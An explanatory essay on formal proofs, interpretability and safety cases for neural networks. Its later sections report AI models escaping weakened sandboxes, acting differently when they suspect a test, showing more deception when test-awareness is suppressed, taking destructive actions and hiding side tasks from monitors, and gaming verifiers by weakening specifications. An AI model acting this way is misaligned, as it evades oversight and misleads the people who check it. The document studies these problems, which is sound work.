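Compact proofs use an explanation of a model to prove how well the model performs. Other researchers try to prove that the explanation itself matches the model. Such a proof doesn't show that the model behaves well, since a dangerous controller can also be explained accurately, but it could help show this. Suppose someone proves that a simplified version of the pump's controller always sets the motor speed within 5 percentage points of the real one, and that the simplified version never goes above 20%. Then the real controller never goes above 25%.

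### Proving that a circuit matches the model

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network and checking on sample inputs that the output hardly changes. An incomplete circuit can pass this test. The pump's controller sets the speed to 10A − 20B percent, and neuron B switches on above 5 bar. At 4.9 bar, neuron A alone gives exactly the right speed, 49%, so A would pass as the whole circuit if tested only there. At 5.4 bar, A alone gives 54%, while the full controller gives 46%.

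In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace the samples with continuous ranges and define two guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input in a small box around each sample, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values.
- **Patching robustness:** on the samples themselves, the outputs stay within δ of each other whatever values the rest of the network takes, provided that the model could produce those values on some input in a stated range.

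If the tolerance is 5 points and the box extends 0.5 bar on either side of 4.9 bar, neuron A alone is not input-robust, because the difference reaches 8 points at 5.4 bar.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so the researchers join the model and the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier α,β-CROWN tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. The researchers start with the whole model as the circuit and go through its parts one by one, removing a part only if the verifier can prove the guarantee without it, so the final circuit keeps the guarantee.

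They compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on samples. The four image networks were small, with 8 to 72 parts (neurons in one network and image filters in the others).

| Task | Average circuit size, tests | Average circuit size, proofs | Tested circuits that were input-robust | Average time, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
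| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that passed the tests therefore failed somewhere in the box, but adding a few parts made them robust. The search with tests took less than a second, and the proofs took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. The robustness figures exclude the 1 to 5% of checks that ran out of time.

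The results for patching robustness were similar. When the researchers found circuits by setting the other parts to zero or to average values, between 33% and 63% of the circuits were robust. However, 31% of these checks on the photographs ran out of time, so the figure for the photographs is less certain.

The boxes are also very small, and larger ones make the circuits less informative. The taxiing network has 8 filters, and its proven circuits used 6.8 of them on average. Doubling the allowed change to each pixel raised the average to 7.9. A circuit containing nearly the whole network will naturally agree with it but explains very little.

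Removing parts one at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit, such as two that cancel each other out. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful. They also prove that this condition holds when a circuit must have both guarantees over suitable ranges.

There may still be a smaller circuit made of different parts. To look for one, the researchers find sets of parts that break the agreement with the model when removed together. Suppose removing A and B together breaks it, removing B and C together does too, and every other such set contains one of these pairs. A faithful circuit must then keep at least one part from each pair, and B alone is enough. On the digit network, this method showed that some circuits from the simpler search were already as small as possible.

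### Does the circuit depend on the examples?

Researchers can also find a different circuit if they choose different examples of the behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to certify that parts of a circuit stay the same when a few examples are added, removed or swapped. The researchers run an existing search many times, each on a random selection of the examples, and count how often it picks each part. They keep the parts it picks almost every time and make no claim about those with mixed results.

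Suppose each run leaves out each example with a probability of 0.9, and the search picks a certain part in more than 90% of runs. If someone changes four examples, a run is unaffected whenever it leaves out all four, which has a probability of

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The change can therefore affect at most about 34% of runs, so the search would still pick the part in more than half of them. With five changes, that majority is no longer certain. The guarantee is statistical, because the researchers estimate these frequencies from a limited number of runs.

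This method doesn't need to run the model through a verifier, so it works on larger models, including GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. On language tasks, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. But a stable circuit can still be unfaithful to the model. A search that returned the same wrong circuit for every set of examples would pass, so Anani and colleagues have to test accuracy separately.

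### Bounding the error of a replacement network

Many interpretations of large language models rely on sparse autoencoders or transcoders. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call these interpretable replacement networks, because people read the features from them and not from the model itself. They asked whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.

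In each sentence, they chose a word with several meanings and made paraphrases by replacing one earlier word with a synonym. They ran the model on the paraphrases and recorded a layer's activations at the chosen word. The lowest and highest values of each activation defined a box. An optimiser then searched the box for the point where the 20 strongest features differed most from those of the original sentence.

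The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the worst layer of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, it fell to 0.27, so the two lists shared about 8 or 9 of their 20 features. The worst layers of the other replacement networks tested, on GPT-2 and four newer models, had overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap for the GPT-2 autoencoder fell to 0.05, or about two shared features.

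These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because a point in the box can combine one paraphrase's value for one activation with another paraphrase's value for the next, and there may be no real sentence that produces that combination. An overlap of 0.27 is the worst the optimiser found in the range spanned by one-word changes, not the measured effect of a particular synonym.

Comparing lists of features also doesn't prove whether the replacement network is right or wrong. The list may change because the model itself is computing something different, and an autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect overlap whatever the model computed.

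Ladner and Althoff therefore bound the difference between the replacement network and what it replaces. For a transcoder, they feed the same activations to the transcoder and the model's MLP, then subtract one output from the other. A verifier then tries to prove that no number in the result is larger than δ anywhere in the box. For an autoencoder, they compare the activations with their reconstruction.

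The verifier bounds this difference directly. Bounding the two outputs separately would give a looser bound on the difference because, like the interval calculation for the pump, it would not account for both outputs depending on the same input.

The verifier gives an upper limit on the largest difference, and an optimiser that searches for points where the difference is large gives a lower limit. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the typical upper limit for the autoencoder was below 1, which is about as much as the model's own activations can differ between paraphrases. Both limits were higher in later layers. Loose bounds could explain the rise in the upper limit but not the rise in the lower one, so the autoencoders there are less faithful.

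The method also worked on an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A typical proof took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. This is possible because each proof covers only one layer and a small box around one sentence.

### Training a replacement network to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty for the size of its possible error range in the box. This lowered the certified bound by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 14 features on average instead of 74.

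The bound was still large, typically about 50, although the box typically extended no more than 0.7 from its centre in any direction. For boxes extending only 0.01 from the centre, retraining worsened the typical bound from 11 to 30. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that the retrained autoencoder reconstructs the original sentences slightly less accurately.

They could also prove very little about which features stay on the list. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach the lowest value it takes in the box. Even after retraining, only 2 or 3 of the original 20 features met this condition. More may stay, but nobody has proved it.

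Ladner and Althoff attribute this result to the model, which changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A faithful interpretation should change when the model's computation changes, so some of the instability may accurately reflect the model. But with an error bound of about 50, the proofs can't show how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the autoencoder.

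This matters to an auditor who judges whether a request is safe by looking at the active features. Someone could reword a harmful request so that the features look harmless, even though the model handles it in the same way. Without a bound that covers such rewordings, a harmless-looking list is weak evidence that the request is safe. Even a tight bound wouldn't prove the request safe, because the replacement network might have no feature for the danger. The labels could also be wrong, since the proof covers only the numbers, not the words people attach to them.

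### Verifying a language model block by block

These proofs take the box at each layer as given. Verifying the interpretation of a whole language model also requires proving that the model's activations stay inside the boxes, or finding another way to combine the results for separate layers.

One option is to follow the error through the model, as in the crosscoder proofs, where each layer could magnify the error before it by a factor of up to K. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives the same kind of rule for whole blocks (an attention layer and an MLP), with a proof that a computer has checked. The rule is correct, but the magnification factors make it useless for real models at present. For five blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Andric's upper limits on K ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If an error of 0.002 passes through two blocks with a K of 200,000, the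 bound on it becomes

0.002 × 200,000² = 80,000,000

The largest error Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2. The errors of the separate blocks were also measurements on a few short prompts, not proven limits. The replacements were copies of the original blocks in a standard format, so they were no easier to understand.

Ladner and Althoff propose to use boxes instead, which avoids multiplying the worst cases of all the blocks. The first block's box would contain a sentence and its paraphrases, and every later block would have a box of its own. For each block, a verifier would have to prove two things:

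- From anywhere in the block's box, the model's activations end up inside the next block's box.
- Everywhere in the box, the replacement network differs from the part it replaces by at most a small δ.

If both hold for every block, the activations stay inside the boxes throughout the model, so the bound on each replacement network applies to every paraphrase. This is assume-guarantee reasoning applied to parts that nobody designed to be verified. It has the same structure as the proof about the simulated racing car, where the exit region of each segment had to lie within the entry region of the next. Here, an argument from the composition route would join the interpretations from the decomposition route.

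So far, the blocks don't fit together. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small. This is partly because the calculated outputs of a block, especially its attention layer, cover a wider range than the real ones. More computation could narrow the calculated range.

Engineers could also enlarge the next box, but the outputs of that block would then spread further and might no longer fit in the box after it. The bound on the replacement network would also get worse. In tests with boxes of equal width in every direction, Ladner and Althoff increased the distance from the centre to each side from 0.1 to 0.5, and the typical bound for autoencoders retrained with their method rose from 95 to about 18,000.

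They think it is more realistic for developers to retrain parts of the model so that its activations vary less when someone rewords a sentence. That could make the boxes fit, but image classifiers trained to be easier to verify have lost accuracy, and the same could happen to a language model.

Even if all the boxes fitted together, the result would cover only one sentence and its paraphrases. It would also compare each replacement network with the model on the model's own activations, but if an explanation feeds one replacement network's output into the next, errors can build up from layer to layer, and the proof would have to account for them.

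## Can what a model has learned be rebuilt as verified code?

Engineers could train a network on a task, work out the algorithm it has learned, write that algorithm as ordinary code, prove that the code meets a specification, and run the code in the network's place. They would do this instead of proving that an explanation matches the network. This is one form of what the Singapore Consensus calls verifiable program synthesis.

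The guarantee can hold even if the explanation isn't faithful. Suppose an engineer misreads the pump's controller and writes code in which neuron B switches on at 4 bar instead of 5. Her code stops the motor at 8 bar instead of 10, which makes the pump less useful. But if she proves that the speed never exceeds 25% between 9 and 10 bar, the proof is still valid, because her code now runs the pump.

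### From a network to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated most of these steps in a system called MIPS. They used small recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task with 100% accuracy on test data. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so MIPS rewrites the weights in a simpler equivalent form and rounds those that are almost whole numbers. It then records the network's hidden states on many examples. If these form tight clusters or a regular grid, MIPS replaces them with bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 more than a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can store them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas that describe how each state leads to the next, and puts them into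 a Python program.

In one task, the network adds two binary numbers, reading one digit of each at a time from right to left. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which two bits can represent. There are 4! = 24 ways to assign pairs of bits to the clusters, and MIPS chose the one that gave the shortest program. One bit was the digit of the answer and the other was the carry. In words, the program does this at each step:

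total = carry + digit of the first number + digit of the second number

answer digit = 1 if the total is odd, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if the total is more than 1, otherwise 0

Only the carry affects later steps, so the algorithm is a machine with two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". To add 3 and 3, which are both 011 in binary, it goes through these steps:

| Step | Digits | Carry before | Total | Answer digit | Carry after |
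|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer, read from right to left, is 110, which is binary for 6. Children learn the same method for adding decimal numbers, and MIPS recovered it without seeing any human-written code for addition.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved it correct using hints for the checker that they also wrote by hand. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the Dafny code fixes the length at 10 digits. That leaves about a million possible pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all.

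### What MIPS could not extract

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that the networks failed to learn perfectly, so in the other 30 cases the network had learned the task but MIPS failed to extract a program from it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the same tasks when asked to write a program from examples, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved.

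Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons why MIPS failed. Some networks had noisy hidden states, which put a few wrong entries into the table MIPS uses to derive its formulas. This happened when the task was to subtract one number's absolute value from another's. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states, for example when they had to report which digit had occurred most often so far. MIPS also failed on addition in bases 3 to 7 and on checking whether brackets balance.

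The search over bit assignments would become impractical for larger machines. Three bits allow 8! = 40,320 assignments, and four allow 16!, or about 21 trillion.

Even a correct program can be hard to read. One MIPS program adds the last two numbers in a list by storing 99 minus each number and later subtracting the result from 99, although the task doesn't require the 99.

### Later work on transformers

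MIPS is now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer to make programs easier to extract. Each attention head fetches a single value, and each small MLP usually combines two numbers. The extracted Python programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't. On binary addition they averaged 99%, which may be good enough for some uses but not for a proof that the program always adds correctly.

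In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary small transformers as RASP-like programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. The researchers then removed the parts of each program that hardly affected its answers. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a text, this reduced the program from 16.2 million lines to three.

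On 22 tasks, a model could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, and extraction worked for 17 of them. It worked for none of the other six tasks. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models that failed on longer inputs had learned a tangle of shortcuts that can't be written as a short program.

They counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Because the two can differ on the remaining inputs, a proof about the program doesn't carry over to the model. Engineers can use the proof if they deploy the program instead, but they then have to check how well it does the task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple program could express a whole language model, though one might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

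### Replacing only some of the parts

Researchers who understand only some parts of a network could rewrite those parts as code and leave the rest unchanged. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried this with attention heads. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 examples of which tokens a head attends to and asked it for a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text. For about $150, they obtained 1,664 programs, one for each head in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The programs determine only which tokens a head attends to, while the model's own weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens.

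Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best matches, increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as little as 16% on average. But many of these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, one of the four models, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs worked no better than deleting them. The program that best matched a head was usually written for a different head, as was the case for 96% of heads in GPT-2. A good match is therefore weak evidence that a program explains what its head is for.

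Hayes and colleagues tested their programs on sample texts but proved nothing about them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, includes a proof about a GPT-2-sized model with a program installed as one of its attention heads. The program finds the opening quotation mark so that the model can close the quotation with the same kind. Somani first removed or replaced several operations that are hard to verify. The proof shows that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly between a single and a double mark on 1,280 fixed prompts, even if the numbers at its output change slightly.

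The proof covers the circuit with all the model's other connections set to zero, and compares only the scores of the two marks. With those connections restored, the model might choose the wrong mark or continue with a different word. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts.

When Somani retrained a much smaller model after installing programs in it, the model recovered its performance by routing information around the programs, so they no longer mattered. For the larger model, Somani therefore froze every weight outside the program's head. This kept training from creating a new route around the program, though it couldn't remove one that already existed.

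After a partial replacement, the guarantees engineers can make depend on how much the remaining network can change the output. Suppose verified code sets the pump's motor speed to at most 20% between 9 and 10 bar, and an opaque network adds a correction. If the correction can be any size, engineers can't guarantee anything about the speed. If another line of code limits the correction to 5 percentage points in either direction, the speed in that range is at most 25% whatever the network does. A tighter limit gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the network less room to make useful corrections. The language models above have no such limit, so later layers can override a replaced head's output.

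### Letting AI write the code directly

Verifying an extracted program requires a specification, and an AI system could write a program from that specification without any extraction. Extraction still has an advantage when a network has found an algorithm that nobody knows, which Michaud and colleagues consider possible.

*Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposed building whole AI systems this way. A language model would write a system in plain code and improve it through small changes. People or other AIs would review each change before accepting it. Reviewers could see the system's goals, delete an unwanted rule without retraining anything, and trace every rule to the change that introduced it. The powerful AI that writes the code would stay inside a laboratory, and only the reviewed code would leave it.

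Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. It gained more than 700 Elo rating points while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. They ask only for code that people can read, because they expect readability to be far easier to achieve than a proof of correctness. But a reviewer can miss a fault in readable code, especially if a more capable AI wrote the code and wants to hide the fault. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge this risk but set it aside as a working assumption.

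A proof would reduce the reliance on reviewers. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. The tasks used Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean, which mathematicians also use to check proofs. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

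| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The tasks are small, and most need fewer than 100 lines of code. One is adding two binary numbers, this time of any length. It belongs to a set of 62 tasks on arithmetic with large numbers, which were much harder than average. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model solved 26% of the set in Dafny and 3% in Verus.

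These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. On an older test, in which a model receives a finished Dafny program and adds only what the checker needs for a proof, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports success rates of 91% and 82% in Dafny for two freely available models, Gemma 4-31B and GPT-OSS-120B. These rates match 10 and 9 tasks out of 11, so the test may have been small.

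### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker compares a program with its specification, not with what people wanted. The proof about the binary adder shows how the two can differ. It establishes that the program gives the same result as Dafny's own addition of 10-digit binary numbers, which drops any eleventh digit. The largest such number is 1,023, so the program provably gives

1,023 + 1 = 0

This is normal for computer arithmetic with a fixed number of digits. But if a plant's software added two pressure readings this way, then even with a correct proof it could treat a dangerously high total as zero.

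A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that the adder's output consist of zeros and ones, a program that always outputs 0 satisfies it. In a sample of solutions that had passed, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones, so roughly a quarter solved a different problem from the intended one. They also had to block attempts to cheat, such as replacing the specification with "true", which every program satisfies.

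AI could write the specifications too, but someone still has to judge whether they express what users need, because no checker can confirm that. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of 189 problems in Lean. It wrote correct specifications for only 52.3% and completed the proof for 4.9%. Better models will probably find more proofs, which a checker can confirm automatically.

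Ordinary tests help here because they don't depend on the formal specification. A tester who expects 1,024 from the adder will notice the zero. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* describes such a check, in which researchers ran verified programs on unusual inputs from a public collection of test cases.

### Skills that may have no short program

The successful examples so far are all tasks with short, exact rules. Recognising a face or understanding a sentence may not have such rules, as Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture suggests. Segerie and Gédéon say the crux of their own proposal is whether general, human-like abilities require neural networks or whether a modular program could have them too.

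They argue that people have underestimated plain code because it is slow to write by hand. Cameras could find faces in 2005 without deep learning. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, those concepts would take 100 million lines, about as many as they estimate for Apple's macOS, and AI could help write them. But finding a face is much easier than recognising whose it is, and nobody has shown that ten lines are enough for a concept such as "cat".

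Their prototype supports the objection more than the proposal. It recognises a type of flower by combining small networks that each detect one part, such as a petal, a leaf or a stem. They could swap one petal detector for another without a noticeable loss, so the parts were modular. But the system was right on 76% of images, where guessing would give 50% and a single network about the size of one detector reached 92%. The parts were also still neural networks rather than plain code.

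Even if someone wrote the 100 million lines of code, people could read them but couldn't verify that they recognise cats, because recognising cats would still have no formal specification.

Supporters can reply that the network can stay and propose answers, while a small verified program makes the decisions that matter for safety. *DafnyBench* (2024) argues that an AI that writes code needs no verification of its own, because it can keep trying until the checker accepts its output. The gatekeeper described earlier applies the same idea to actions.

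How much this achieves depends on what the verified program can check for itself. Suppose a network at an office entrance compares visitors' faces with photographs of the staff, and verified code opens the door only if the network reports a match and the visitor has a valid badge. A mistake by the network then can't let in anyone without a badge. But a mistake could still let in a thief with a stolen badge, and the proof doesn't rule that out. If the company abolishes badges, the code can guarantee only that the door stays closed unless the network reports a match.

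## What can each route contribute to a decision to deploy a model now?

Developers release models without a full explanation of them or a proof about them, so they need another way to show why a release is acceptable. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The argument divides one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

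*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. It equates "safe enough" with not posing an unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Whether a model is safe enough also depends on its use, since one that is safe enough to summarise reports may not be safe enough to run a power grid.

### One claim and two kinds of evidence

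Suppose a company wants an AI agent to do about a million bug-fixing tasks a year on its software. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it from reaching other computers. The company claims that the agent will not send company files to outsiders. It supports this with two smaller claims, that the agent rarely tries to send them and that the sandbox stops it when it does.

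To support the first, testers give the agent 3,000 simulated tasks and see no attempts. As with the pump's gauge readings, they can state with 95% confidence that attempts occur on fewer than 0.1% of such tasks. The agent could still make up to 1,000 attempts a year. If the sandbox stops 99% of them, up to 10 succeed.

Interpretability could help test the claim that the agent rarely tries to send files. The agent may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Researchers could look for a pattern in its activations that represents being tested, suppress it and repeat the tasks. If the agent now tries to send files, the 0.1% figure is not evidence of how often it would try in real work. If it still doesn't try, the figure becomes more credible, although the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

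A component proof would apply to the sandbox. Engineers could prove that all the agent's traffic passes through one gateway, and that the gateway forwards data only to a list of approved addresses. The proof would hold however often the agent tried to send data elsewhere, and whatever its reasons. But the agent could still hide files in a code upload to an approved address.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

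Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developers never intended, consists of eight claims. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. The company gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of the finished ones. It judges that each reason alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

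Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each reason divides the odds by 3. Four independent reasons give odds of

1 to 3⁴ = 1 to 81

which is a probability of about 1.2%. If all four really rest on the same observation, it should count only once, and the probability is 25%. One possible shared weakness is that models behave well when they notice a test. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

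Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, keeps the August conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The main new evidence about the model's alignment is behavioural. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated behavioural audit as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. The audit puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 got the best score so far.

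Outside testers did not check this conclusion in the same depth. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days. It studied whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment.

### What the internal analyses found

Anthropic's researchers also look inside their models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out three weeks before the Opus 5.5 card. It puts the analyses of the model's internals under the heading of how reliable the alignment assessment is, where the finding about the bug-fixing agent also belonged. These analyses take up about 4 of the assessment's 49 pages, which is only a rough measure of their weight, and the other 45 pages are mostly about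 behaviour. The card's table of contents has no entry for formal proof.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal method that turns activations into ordinary text. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a written description in place of the list of latents.

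During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but didn't say so in its output. But training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

A finding about Opus 4.7 was more worrying. According to one commentator's account of its system card, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, its deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than it had in any earlier generation. Anthropic called this moderately concerning and released the model.

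Anthropic reported in the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This affects the choice of remedy, because explaining a rule more clearly probably won't much improve a model that already recognises it is breaking the rule.

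None of these findings stopped a release. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So far, the internal analyses have mainly helped to interpret behavioural results, and there is little public evidence that any decision has rested on them alone.

Behavioural results increasingly need that help. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what they write in their reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

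The problem is clearer in the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most scenarios, the model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

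The percentages can't show how much of this large apparent improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from the model recognising the test. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, but does not list formal proof.

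Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards in detail, argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk ratings rest on "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. He thinks the decisions are usually good, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but he wants to know in advance what biology test score would change Anthropic's mind. A reader of the earlier Opus 4.8 card objected that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

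The composition route does better on the point Mowshowitz criticizes, because a specification sets the pass mark before anyone runs the verifier, so nobody can adjust it to suit the result. Developers could also set pass marks in advance for ordinary tests, without any formal proofs.

### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI thought it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability. It recommended tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested and setting thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines covered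 only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. It also delayed some work and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment. It restricts what a model's programs may do, runs them in virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to get out. OpenAI also monitors what models write and do, because its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July showed that sandboxing alone is not enough.

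Component proofs could contribute soonest to sandboxing, because a sandbox is ordinary software and "no data from the cluster reaches the internet" is much easier to specify than "the model has no harmful aims". OpenAI's escape tests resemble the attacks in DARPA's HACMS programme, but in HACMS a proof about the kernel also covered attacks nobody had tried.

AI may reduce the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. A cluster is a different kind of problem, though, because it runs far more code than the verified seL4 kernel and engineers change that code all the time. They would also have to describe every connection correctly, including any they had forgotten.

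### How aircraft and cars are different

In aviation, which OpenAI uses as a comparison, the rules for large passenger aircraft require that no single failure cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. Regulators usually take "extremely improbable" to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

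Engineers therefore estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers have to justify the assumption of independence by looking for causes that could make both parts fail, which would be hard for two neural networks trained on the same data.

Aircraft software gets different treatment, because engineers have no good way to measure its failure rate. For the most critical programs, developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find code that serves no stated purpose. A trained network has no such links, since nobody wrote its weights to meet a requirement. The decomposition route could in principle supply some of them by finding the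 circuit that implements a requirement. It would also have to show that the remaining weights do nothing harmful, and current explanations are too incomplete for that.

Approval of a component doesn't automatically carry over to the whole. A manufacturer can get a standard radio approved, but installing it in a particular aircraft needs separate approval. The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, and the carmaker has to check that they are true. This is a contract in the sense used on the composition route. A hospital that buys access to a language model can't make a similar check if the developer can't state the conditions under which the model behaves safely.

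Another difference is that an aviation authority approves aircraft designs, whereas OpenAI decides whether to release its own models. An internal advisory group may review the decision, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Barez, Wu and colleagues organise *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their November 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, around this question. The survey argues for looking inside models because safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and tests while pursuing other aims. A safe model and a deceptive one could give the same answers in every test, so anything that distinguishes them before deployment would be inside the models.

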